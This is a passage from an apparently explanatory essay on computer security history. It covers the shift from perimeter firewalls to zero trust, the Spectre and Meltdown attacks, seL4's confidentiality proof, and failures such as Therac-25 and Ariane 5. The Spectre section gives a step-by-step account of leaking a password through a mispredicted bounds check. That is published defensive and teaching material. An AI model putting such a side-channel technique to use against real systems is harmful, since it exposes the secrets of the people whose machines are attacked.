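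Android's figures give the critics a better argument. Android already had canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation in 2019, when it recorded 223 memory-safety flaws. Those defences made flaws harder to exploit, but the number of flaws fell only as Google changed the language it used for new code.

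## From the network perimeter to zero trust

Few companies in the 1990s could find and fix the flaws in every computer they owned, so most guarded the point where their network met the internet. This approach, called perimeter security, assumed that a company's people and data stayed inside its network, which stopped being true. Its replacement, zero trust, checks requests for access wherever they come from, much as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

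### One guarded border

A firewall is a device that controls which traffic may pass between an organisation's network and the internet. It might let outsiders deliver email but stop them from copying files. Computers behind it can usually reach each other freely. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can go anywhere inside.

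*The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) shows why companies found the network perimeter attractive. Around the time of the Morris worm in 1988, a check of 1,300 computers inside AT&T's Bell Labs found known security holes in more than 300. An intruder who tried ten of the computers at random would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one vulnerable machine (1 − (1000/1300)¹⁰). Nobody could maintain all of these machines, because researchers often installed an operating system and then forgot about it, but guarding a single gateway was manageable.

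AT&T's gateway kept the worm out because it ran neither of the programs that the worm exploited. The company also had a second, unguarded link to the outside, but by luck administrators shut down the few outside machines that could use it before the worm got across.

Perimeter security assumed that a computer's location on the network showed whether it deserved trust. This was roughly true while employees worked in company buildings on company computers. Cheswick already had doubts, writing that the gateway left AT&T's internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". He designed its replacement to keep protecting those machines even if an attacker took full control of the outermost one.

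### How the border stopped working

In 2003, security chiefs from companies such as BP, ICI and Royal Mail founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against reliance on the network perimeter. They named it after the biblical city whose walls fell. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) tells the forum's history using its archives and interviews with four founders.

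The founders' companies had to open their networks to more and more outsiders. Oil companies, for example, exchanged data with the firms that did their seismic surveys, and some of their own staff worked in other companies' offices. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, recalled that AstraZeneca's network had 137,000 active addresses in the 1990s, behind a firewall with about 2,500 undocumented rules. He called the border a sieve that kept out only the lumps, meaning unskilled attackers.

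Employees also began to work from home on laptops and phones, and companies moved data to cloud services, which run on other firms' computers. Honest employees could now be working outside the network perimeter, and a thief could get inside it with a stolen password.

The design did the most harm after a break-in. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication that defines the newer approach, compares the inside of such a network to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed through a single checkpoint counts as safe. Similarly, an intruder who controlled one office computer could move on to the others, which security engineers call lateral movement.

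### The attack on Google and BeyondCorp

In late 2009 intruders broke into Google and stole intellectual property. Google disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010 and said it came from China. *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019) reports that the same attackers targeted at least 20 organisations. According to Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, the company had been building high walls, and anyone who got past them "had wide internal access".

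Google responded with BeyondCorp, a redesign that treats the company's own office network as no safer than a coffee shop's. Google moved its internal applications onto the internet, behind an access proxy, a server that checks each request before passing it on. Ward and Beyer give the example of an application that engineers use to review each other's code. The proxy confirms that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is one Google manages, and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, it refuses the request. The checks are the same whether the engineer is at Google's headquarters or in an airport.

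*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which a laptop's trust level depends on its condition. A laptop missing some minor updates loses access to some applications, while one missing a critical update may reach only the services that can repair it. A laptop reported stolen can reach nothing.

This requires Google to know the state of every device. Its inventory combined more than 15 sources of data and took in about three million changes a day. The sources often identified the same laptop differently, one by its serial number and another by the serial number of its hard drive. A typing mistake made when a shipment arrived could later lock an employee out.

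### One request under the NIST standard

NIST's *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (1994) is an introduction to firewalls. In its 2020 publication, NIST instead tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already on their network. In one arrangement it describes, the following steps take place when a human resources employee opens the staff database from a company laptop.

1. **Request.** A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, a service that sets up and closes connections. The administrator passes it to the policy engine, which makes the decision.
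2. **Identity.** The policy engine looks up the employee's account and how the employee proved who they were, for example with a password and a code from a phone.
3. **Device.** It compares the laptop with the organisation's records, including which software the laptop runs and whether it has the latest security updates.
4. **Decision.** It applies the rules for the staff database. It may also consider the time, the location, reports of current attacks, and whether the employee is behaving unusually. It then records its answer.
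5. **Enforcement.** If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. The database communicates only with this gateway, so a refused request never reaches it.
6. **Ending.** The connection closes when the work is done, when it times out, or when the administrator withdraws its approval.

A thief who steals only the employee's password should fail at the second step, which requires the code from the phone. One who also tricks the employee into revealing the code should fail at the third, which requires a company laptop. Rose and colleagues concede that a thief who has both the login details and the laptop may still be able to read the staff database. But the thief can't use them to reach other systems, such as the payment system, unless the employee had access to those too.

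### Complete mediation again

Checking requests in this way is complete mediation, which Smith judged in 2012 to have fallen out of use because no single device on a network had enough information to decide whether to allow a request. BeyondCorp was checking every request in 2014, and NIST's publication followed in 2020. Both designs deal with his objection by collecting the information in one place and deciding each request there.

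NIST's version of the principle is a little weaker than the original. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions on each request, but its detailed rules allow an organisation to check once per session and rely on a login from "sometime recently". The organisation sets its own policy on how often to check again.

Like Multics, Google stores some answers to save time. It works out each device's trust level in advance and sends it to the gateways. Osborn and colleagues report that a change usually takes effect in less than a second, so storing the trust levels reduces security only a little.

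A policy engine also resembles a reference monitor, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify the engine completely. Google calculated trust levels from dozens of facts about each device, drawn from many other systems, and a mistake in any of those systems could change the result. Osborn and colleagues admit that exceptions made it harder to explain why the system had refused someone. Complete mediation returned without the small, simple mechanism that the 1975 paper recommended alongside it.

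### Why the change took thirty years

Cheswick's warning came 30 years before NIST's publication, and others shared his concern. Spencer and Pizio describe a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a group that oversees the internet's technical design, where participants worried that firewalls created a false sense of security. According to the workshop's report, companies used firewalls anyway because setting up many separate computers securely was too much work.

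Members of the Jericho Forum wanted better ways to manage identities, and common standards so that products from different companies would work together. They believed manufacturers were not building these things because everyone still thought of security in terms of network borders. Simmonds recalled telling manufacturers, "If you build it, we will buy it," and that 30 global organisations had large budgets ready to spend.

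The basic design was available by 2005, when *The Jericho Forum*, a conference paper, described a network in which central services checked identity and permissions, so that people could work from anywhere with less need for a conventional firewall. In October 2013 the Forum declared success and announced that it would close. Dobson and Hietala (2013) wrote on behalf of its parent organisation that the disappearance of the perimeter was now an established "fact". This was a fair description of how companies worked but premature about how they protected themselves, since Ward and Beyer wrote a year later that virtually every company still relied on firewalls.

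Google's experience suggests that old software hindered the move to zero trust at least as much as old thinking did. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that installing the new system for admitting devices to the network took years, and connecting it to the device inventory took several more. Some engineering design programs were built to open files directly from a shared server, which the new network did not allow. Google wrote a simulator that ran on employees' computers and recorded which traffic the new network would block. According to Ward and Beyer, the simulator began to block that traffic only after more than 99.99% of a computer's traffic had been acceptable for 30 days.

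Google also had an unusual advantage because most of its heavily used internal applications already ran in a web browser. Once it put these behind the access proxy, it moved more than half of its computers to the new network within a year. The move would have been much harder for a company that depended on older desktop programs.

The difference in effort probably explains most of the delay. One department can buy a firewall and install it in front of the whole network. Zero trust needs an accurate list of people and devices, and somebody has to adapt or replace each application that can't work with it. Google did this after a serious attack and with strong support from its management, but most companies hadn't had a similar shock and didn't have engineers like Google's.

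### Adoption and evidence of effect

Governments have since made zero trust policy. In May 2021 President Biden gave US federal agencies 60 days to draw up plans for adopting it. These plans did not guarantee full adoption, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. In *Going Beyond Zero* (2026), Adkins and Ramamoorthy, two Google security executives, call zero trust the standard for good security in companies.

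Its effect on break-ins is much harder to establish. Adkins and Ramamoorthy say that BeyondCorp has made Google's users safer, but give no figures. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that the project more than paid for itself, but the gain they describe is in working time, because employees away from the office no longer had to set up a special connection to the company network. Osborn and colleagues do report a security benefit, which is that keeping an accurate inventory helped raise the share of computers with the latest security updates.

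A simple comparison of organisations with and without zero trust would not show whether it prevents attacks, because those that adopt it tend to replace old software and improve their logins at the same time, and either change could prevent attacks on its own. In 2020, NIST also listed how attackers would respond to zero trust as a gap in knowledge. The strongest argument for zero trust therefore comes from its design. If a stolen account opens only a few applications, the thief gets less, just as a narrower rule would have limited the Capital One breach.

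### A sales label and a new weak point

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced the name "zero trust" in 2010. Spencer and Pizio find that the Jericho Forum had already made nearly all the arguments in Kindervag's two papers, but the name gave manufacturers something they could sell. Kindervag also presented the crunchy shell and chewy centre as what security professionals had wanted, although Cheswick had used the image to point out a weakness.

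NIST describes zero trust as a set of guiding principles rather than a single architecture, so no single product can supply it. Most organisations adopt it only in part, so buyers can infer little from the label about how a particular network works. They would learn more by asking which requests a product checks and what happens when the policy engine is unavailable.

The more serious criticism is that identity systems have become a single point of failure. Rose and colleagues warn that a hijacked policy administrator could give access to resources that should stay closed, and that an organisation might be unable to work at all if the policy engine went offline. In 2023 attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proofs of login that passed the system's checks, and so read email at the US State and Commerce departments.

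The critics are right about this, but the old design was worse in one important way, because an intruder could start from any computer behind the firewall, including the hundreds at Bell Labs with known holes. Under zero trust, an intruder who wants access to everything has to attack the identity system or an administrator's account. An organisation can concentrate its best protection there, and NIST advises logging every change to the policy engine and running copies of it in several places. These precautions matter more than buying a product sold as zero trust.

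### Google's second redesign

Twelve years after announcing BeyondCorp, Google concluded that BeyondCorp also rested on outdated assumptions. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) lists three: that users are people, that they act at human speed, and that checks belong in front of applications. Google's new system is designed to check each action on each piece of data, partly because AI agents make far more requests than employees do. Valente wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by InfoQ (2026), that doing this at scale "seemed like overkill at first".

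Suppose a thief buys the password of a contractor who writes software. BeyondCorp would check whether the contractor may use the company's document store. The new system also checks whether the particular document is related to the contractor's work. If it isn't, the thief needs the document owner's approval.

Answering that question takes judgement, and Google uses AI to work out what each document contains and what each person is supposed to be doing. These judgements will sometimes block honest employees or let a careful thief through, and a system that relied entirely on them would be hard to verify in advance because they change. Google therefore keeps a layer of fixed rules underneath.

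## Spectre and Meltdown: guarantees that rested on the processor

A zero trust gateway, a web browser and a program written in Rust all depend on the processor to carry out their checks. Their designers also assumed that a refused request leaves no trace. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that work even when the software has no mistakes. They showed that fast processors keep traces of discarded work and that attackers can read secrets from those traces.

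### How a wrong guess leaves a trace

Fetching a number from main memory can take several hundred processor clock cycles, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory on the chip. A program can't look inside the cache, but it can time its reads, and a quick read means the data was already in the cache.

The processor still often has to wait for data from memory. Programs are full of branches, such as "if the password is right, continue", and the value that decides a branch may not have arrived yet. In a technique called speculative execution, the processor guesses the outcome from what happened at that branch before, saves its place and carries on. A correct guess saves time, and after a wrong one the processor discards the results and returns to the saved place.

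*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that when a processor guesses wrongly which instructions to run next, it undoes their results but not their changes to the cache. People had thought wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undid them, but the attack uses the changes that remain in the cache.

1. A program holds a list of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. When someone asks for an entry, the program checks that the number is below 16. It then reads the entry and uses its value, which is between 0 and 255, to pick one of 256 slots in a second table.
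2. The attacker asks for valid entries several times, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
3. The attacker clears the list's length and all 256 slots from the cache.
4. The attacker asks for an entry far beyond the end of the list, at the place in memory where the program keeps a password. The first letter there is T, which computers store as 84.
5. The processor has to wait for the list's length. It guesses that the check will pass, reads the 84 and fetches slot 84.
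6. The length arrives, and the processor discards everything it did in step 5. The program refuses the request, as it should, but slot 84 is still in the cache.
7. The attacker times a read of each slot. Slot 84 is the quick one, so the letter is T.

Repeating this with other positions reveals the rest of the password. Kocher and colleagues read about 10,000 characters a second on an ordinary tablet with unoptimized code.

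In a second form of Spectre, the attacker picks a fragment of the victim's code that would leak a secret and trains the processor to predict that the next jump leads there. This resembles the code-reuse attacks that followed non-executable memory, but it works even if the victim's program has no bugs. The attacker can also do the training from a different program on the same processor.

### How Meltdown differs

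Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's memory map, marked as off limits, because this made switching to the kernel faster. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that Intel processors enforced this restriction too late. A program could read a forbidden address and use the value to choose which part of its own memory to access before the processor raised an error and discarded the work.

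Meltdown therefore doesn't require suitable code in a victim's program or training the processor to guess wrongly, because the attacker writes all the instructions. On Linux and Apple's Mac operating system, the kernel's map covers all the computer's physical memory, so an ordinary program could read all of it, including passwords saved in the Firefox browser. Lipp and colleagues read memory at 503 kilobytes a second with an error rate of 0.02%. At that speed, copying 8 gigabytes takes about four and a half hours. They could not make the attack work on AMD or Arm processors, whereas Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm.

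### Guarantees that failed together

| Protection | What it relied on | What attackers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of programs from each other and from the kernel | The processor refuses forbidden reads | Meltdown read the kernel's memory, and Spectre read another program's |
| Browser sandboxes | Code from a web page can reach only its own data | JavaScript read the private memory of the browser process running it |
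| Memory-safe languages | Every read passes a bounds check | The processor read past the end of the list before the check finished |
| Rules for leak-free cryptographic code | A secret never decides which branch the code takes or which address it reads | The processor could run other code that broke the rule |

This was a large-scale common-cause failure, because the protections came from different people and worked in different ways but all assumed that work the processor discarded would leave no trace. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) concluded that on the processors of the time no programming language could keep secrets from hostile code running in the same process. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) notes that such attacks also get past control-flow integrity. Address randomisation hardly helped either, since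 on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory Meltdown needed at most 128 tries to find where Linux had put its map of physical memory.

The failure was limited because attackers could read data but not change it. Bounds checks still prevented the memory corruption they were meant to prevent.

### What the seL4 proof had assumed

The seL4 kernel is the hardest case because its developers had a mathematical proof that it keeps information confidential. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published the proof in *seL4* (2013). It covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C and took about 51 person-months. It built on the 2009 proof of correctness, which had taken about 25 person-years.

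The kernel divides programs into partitions, and a policy sets which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem is that a partition can't learn another's private contents unless the policy allows it. The threat model assumes that all programs are malicious, work together, and were written with knowledge of the kernel's code.

Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code, the partition configuration and about 450 lines of assembly code were correct. They also assumed that devices did not write directly to memory and that only the timer could interrupt the processor. They explicitly left out timing, and their hardware model had no clock fine enough to show whether a read was quick or slow. They wrote that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4.

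Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, writes that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. That is true if the guarantee means that secrets don't leak from a computer running seL4, but not if it means the theorem, which never covered timing. The assumption that the hardware was correct arguably held too, since vulnerable processors still produced the right results and no official description guaranteed anything about the cache. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* now lists the assumption that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and says that this is known to be false and that the conclusion holds only for channels in the model.

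An accurate list of exclusions did not make people expect the attack. On 25 December 2017, nine days before the disclosure, contributors to seL4's mailing list discussed a Linux patch that removed most of the kernel from programs' memory maps. In *x86 kernel address space side channels* (cmr, 2017), one contributor calls timing leaks unavoidable on x86 processors and doubts that seL4 is really affected. By April 2018, the seL4 project had released x86 protections against both attacks (seL4, 2018).

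### Repairs and their costs

The Linux patch KAISER was designed to stop attackers from finding the kernel's randomised location, but it became the main defence against Meltdown. It gives each program two memory maps, and the one in use while the program runs leaves out nearly all of the kernel, so a forbidden read has no data to fetch. Microsoft's *KVA Shadow* (2018) describes the Windows version. Switching maps takes time, so programs that frequently call the kernel slow down most.

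Spectre required changes to programs themselves. Mcilroy and colleagues tried several in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how much they slowed a standard set of test programs.

| Repair in V8 | What it protects against | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, which makes the processor wait | Guesses that a check will pass | 2.8 times as long |
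| Retpoline, a replacement for jumps whose destination the processor would guess | Misdirected jumps | 1.52 times as long |
| Masking of list positions | Reads past the end of a list | 10% |
| Masking after every kind of check | Wrong guesses about types as well as lengths | 19% |

Masking slows a program less than a barrier does because the processor can keep running ahead of the check. The compiler adds a calculation that gives 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, and multiplies the list position by the result. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it reads entry 0 instead of the password. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing when the program runs as intended, so the calculation looks unnecessary, and one V8 engineer accidentally removed some of the protections while making the compiler's output faster.

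Browser makers also made their clocks less precise. Kocher and colleagues had already worked around an imprecise clock in Chrome by running a second piece of code that only counted. Mcilroy and colleagues then proved that an attacker can amplify a tiny timing difference enough for even an imprecise clock to detect it.

Chrome eventually switched to site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes. A hostile page can still read the memory of its own process, but that memory no longer contains another site's passwords. The main drawback is higher memory use, an increase Google estimated at 10% to 13%. Site isolation also relies on the processor to keep processes apart, so it works only as long as the repairs for Meltdown and for misdirected jumps keep working.

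### Why Meltdown was easier to fix

Meltdown read kernel memory that the memory map already marked as off limits, so the processor only had to enforce that mark sooner to stop it. Lipp and colleagues suggested doing this with little overhead by keeping the kernel in the upper half of the address range, so that the address alone would show whether a read was allowed. In March 2018 Intel said that it would redesign its processors to help protect against Meltdown and misdirected jumps, but not against the bounds-check form of Spectre.

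In the bounds-check attack, the program reads its own memory, which the hardware permits. Only the program's check separates the list from the password, and the processor can't distinguish a check that protects a secret from the program's many other branches. Stopping all guesses would protect every secret guarded this way, but it could make programs much slower, as the barrier figures show.

Hiding changes to the cache is not enough either. *PerSpectron* (2026) lists older hardware proposals such as InvisiSpec, which hides the effects of a guess on the cache until the processor confirms the guess. But Kocher and colleagues had warned that almost any observable effect could leak the secret. For example, if a wrong guess keeps the multiplication circuit busy, the next multiplication has to wait, and an attacker can measure the delay.

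Mcilroy and colleagues found one variant hardest to defend against. In it, the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, and so works with an out-of-date value. They wrote that it defeated every countermeasure they could think of, and that they did not believe software could effectively prevent it.

Meltdown could largely be fixed, but related attacks soon appeared. Although researchers and manufacturers agreed that KAISER stopped the original attack, *Fallout* (2019) describes how ordinary programs could still read data that the kernel had just written.

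### Attacks and defences since 2025

Seven years after the disclosure, researchers were still finding ways round the repairs. In May 2025 a team at ETH Zurich showed that recent Intel processors sometimes recorded a prediction under the wrong privilege level. This let an ordinary program influence the processor's predictions while it ran the kernel, despite hardware protection meant to prevent that. In July AMD disclosed a new group of timing attacks on its processors. It had found them while investigating a report by Microsoft researchers, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), which tests whether processors leak information across the boundaries meant to isolate programs.

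Newer defences are more selective than the barriers of 2018. *dfence* (2026) combines hardware and software to place finer-grained barriers, and it covers both the bounds-check attack and the out-of-date values that Mcilroy and colleagues could not handle. *Triosecuris* (2026) presents a protection against misdirected jumps, with a formal proof.

*CCX* (2026), which describes a way to run programs built for Intel's protected memory areas on Arm processors, is more pessimistic. The system adds barriers wherever a program enters or leaves a protected area, but the paper considers absolute claims about such attacks nearly impossible because most hardware countermeasures "have proven insufficient over time". The record since 2018 supports this view for existing processors, but it doesn't rule out such claims for a processor designed from the start to prevent leaks.

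### Warnings since 1973

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program trusted with private data could leak it to the program's author through a covert channel. For example, the program could vary how heavily it used the computer, which would change how fast another program ran. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, calls confining such a program one of the oldest problems in operating systems research. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as little machinery between users as possible. A processor's cache is one kind of shared machinery.

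Some engineers acted on this. The Orange Book required a search for covert channels from class B2 upward. In 1991 engineers at Digital described how their VAX security kernel blurred the computer's clocks, the same remedy that browser makers tried in 2018. By 2005 Bernstein had used cache timing to attack AES, and cryptographers began to write code that avoided such leaks. But makers of ordinary processors kept adding shared parts that made programs faster.

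The warnings were also less complete than they look in hindsight. They explained how a secret could leak through any shared component whose state affects timing. But as Mcilroy and colleagues point out, earlier attacks only observed work that a program actually did, so a programmer could protect the few programs that handled secrets. Spectre made processors do work that no correct run of the program contains, and it could reach data that the program was not using. Nobody had clearly warned of that, although the techniques Spectre exploited had been in use for decades.

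By the measures used for the other cases, the idea of covert channels survived well in citations but poorly in practice. It still counts as durable knowledge because it correctly identified a weakness in machines that did not yet exist. It was also useful where someone turned it into a definite test. The seL4 team had to prove that no partition could signal to another through stored data, and the attempt exposed several channels, including one that involved deleting shared objects. Some surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The advice to "share less" gave processor designers no such test, and no way to weigh a possible leak against a sure gain in speed.

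Ignoring the warning may have been a reasonable bet for most computers. Customers got decades of faster machines, and three weeks after the disclosure nobody had reported a criminal use of either attack. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who only reads memory may leave nothing in a log. The bet was much worse for cloud companies, which run strangers' programs on the same machine.

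### Contracts for what hardware may leak

A processor's instruction set is an abstraction layer that defines the commands the processor accepts and their results. Traditionally, it doesn't specify what an observer can learn from how long those commands take. Kocher and colleagues therefore asked manufacturers to state clearly what a processor may and may not reveal. In a paper later in 2018, Ge, Yuval Yarom and Gernot Heiser called for a new "hardware-software contract".

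Such a contract can be exact. Let *C*(*p*, *s*) be everything that the contract allows an attacker to learn when program *p* runs with secret *s*, and let *H*(*p*, *s*) be everything the attacker can measure on the real processor. The processor keeps the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets *s* and *t*,

*C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *t*) implies *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *t*).

If two secrets are indistinguishable under the contract, they must also be indistinguishable on the hardware. The programmer has to make sure that *C* is the same for all secrets.

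The old rules for cryptographic code amounted to an unwritten contract in which *C* lists the branches and addresses of the correct run. In the password example, the correct run only refuses the request, so *C* is the same whether the letter is T or U. But *H* differs because T leaves slot 84 in the cache and U leaves slot 85, so the processor violates the contract. Under a more permissive contract, *C* also lists addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. *C* then differs between T and U, which means the processor satisfies the contract and the programmer has to add a barrier or a mask. A contract doesn't remove the leak by itself, but it specifies whether the processor's designers or the programmer must prevent it, and it gives both something to test or prove.

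Arm and Intel already make limited promises of this kind by publishing lists of instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they handle. Manufacturers would find a complete contract harder to accept, since it would restrict future designs and might reveal how current ones work.

The seL4 researchers want a contract that lets the kernel control every shared part that affects timing. Their approach, time protection, divides the large caches between partitions. When the kernel switches partitions, it resets the smaller caches and other shared parts to a fixed state. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the reset may take longer if the last partition was busy. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible on hardware that meets this contract. But *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), which defines the property formally,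 reports that a test version of seL4 could not close every channel because existing processors lacked the necessary controls.

Researchers have since moved time protection to RISC-V, whose open design let them add the missing hardware support. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes what a proof for the kernel's actual C code still requires. Until someone completes that proof, seL4's guarantee excludes timing, as it did in 2013. The AI-written proofs of 2026 also leave out unexpected hardware behaviour.

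## Reliability engineering when hardware gave way to software

Software engineers left programs open to Spectre because they relied on a simplified picture of hardware. Safety engineers working on aircraft, rockets and medical machines had already made the reverse mistake. They had good methods for calculating the risk from pumps, relays and valves, and they kept using those methods as computers took over the work of those parts. Their risk estimates therefore left out mistakes in the software.

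### The hardware toolkit

Reliability calculations begin with failure rates. If a certain type of pump fails to start in 100 of 10,000 attempts, engineers expect another pump of that type to fail about once in 100 attempts.

Two methods connect the failure of a part to an accident. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which NASA and the US military were using by the early 1970s, starts with the parts. An engineer lists every part, the ways it can break and what would happen next, then scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough order for fixing the failures. Fault tree analysis works backward from the accident. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile for the US Air Force (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis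 Techniques*). The analyst writes the accident at the top, asks which combinations of events would cause it, and repeats the question for each event until the answers are simple failures.

Suppose a chemical plant has an emergency cooling system with one electricity supply and two pumps, either of which is enough. The accident at the top of the tree is "no cooling when needed". It happens if the supply fails **or** if pump A **and** pump B both fail to start. Each pump fails once in 100 starts and the supply fails once in 1,000, so:

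- both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- no cooling: 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

The tree also shows where to spend money. With a third pump, the probability of all the pumps failing would be 0.000001, but the total would only drop from 0.0011 to about 0.0010. A backup generator that fails once in 100 starts would reduce the total to about 0.00011, a tenfold improvement.

The second pump is an example of redundancy, the use of spare copies so that one failure does no harm. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the pumps fail independently, so that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. This is often a fair assumption for parts that wear out or break at random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable for computer hardware if the copies have separate cases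 and power supplies and good shielding. Even so, hardware copies sometimes fail together, for instance when a single vibration damages all three copies of an aircraft part.

Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and each one causes a failure when an input triggers it. Failures can look random because the inputs are unpredictable, but two copies of a program that receive the same input will fail in the same way.

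### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In *Medical Devices*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, government records and letters.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong. The beam hit a target, and a metal filter then absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a dangerous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

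AECL's engineers drew up a fault tree for the new machine in 1983. They treated the computer as hardware that might break and excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. They gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and "Computer selects wrong energy" 10⁻¹¹. Leveson found no justification for either number.

In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected it within seconds and the screen showed the settings as verified, but the software could miss a correction made that quickly. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading far below the one prescribed. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the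 key to proceed. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. An engineer from the manufacturer, AECL, who came to test the machine reportedly said that it could not overdose anyone.

Investigators later found related mistakes in the software of the Therac-20, but these had injured nobody because the machine's hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 gives unusually good evidence for a hard barrier that does not depend on the part it guards against. AECL's eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included hardware safeguards against software errors. The lesson has lasted only partly. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

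### Ariane 5

Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the machine's programming errors were fairly unusual. In most accidents involving computers, they write, the requirements were wrong, so the program did what its designers asked for in a situation they had not considered. This happened on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the following sequence of events.

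1. Two units measured the rocket's movement, one active and one ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.
2. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on earlier rockets this made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Launch crews had used the feature once, in 1989.
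3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number that depended on this speed grew past 32,767, the largest that the software could store in the space provided.
4. The backup unit detected an error and shut down. In the next 72-millisecond cycle the active unit did the same.
5. The main computer read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

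Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven numbers that might grow too large and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these numbers were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The margin had been wide enough on the previous rocket but was too small on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three numbers against a flight path, and the companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' requirements.

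Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random breakdown, because its twin is probably healthy. The Board traced the shutdown rule to a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" that ran through the whole project. The rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem, but engineers had replaced the units with simulations in the tests of the complete flight control system. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes complete tests with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, and a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best estimate.

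### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If identical programs fail together, an obvious remedy is to use different ones. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, separate teams write programs from the same specification. The system runs all the programs at once and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion (3*p*², where *p* is one in a million). By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two different programs to control the wing flaps of its A310.

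Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

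The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. To find out how often they should fail together by chance, let *p*ᵢ be the share of tests on which version *i* failed. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

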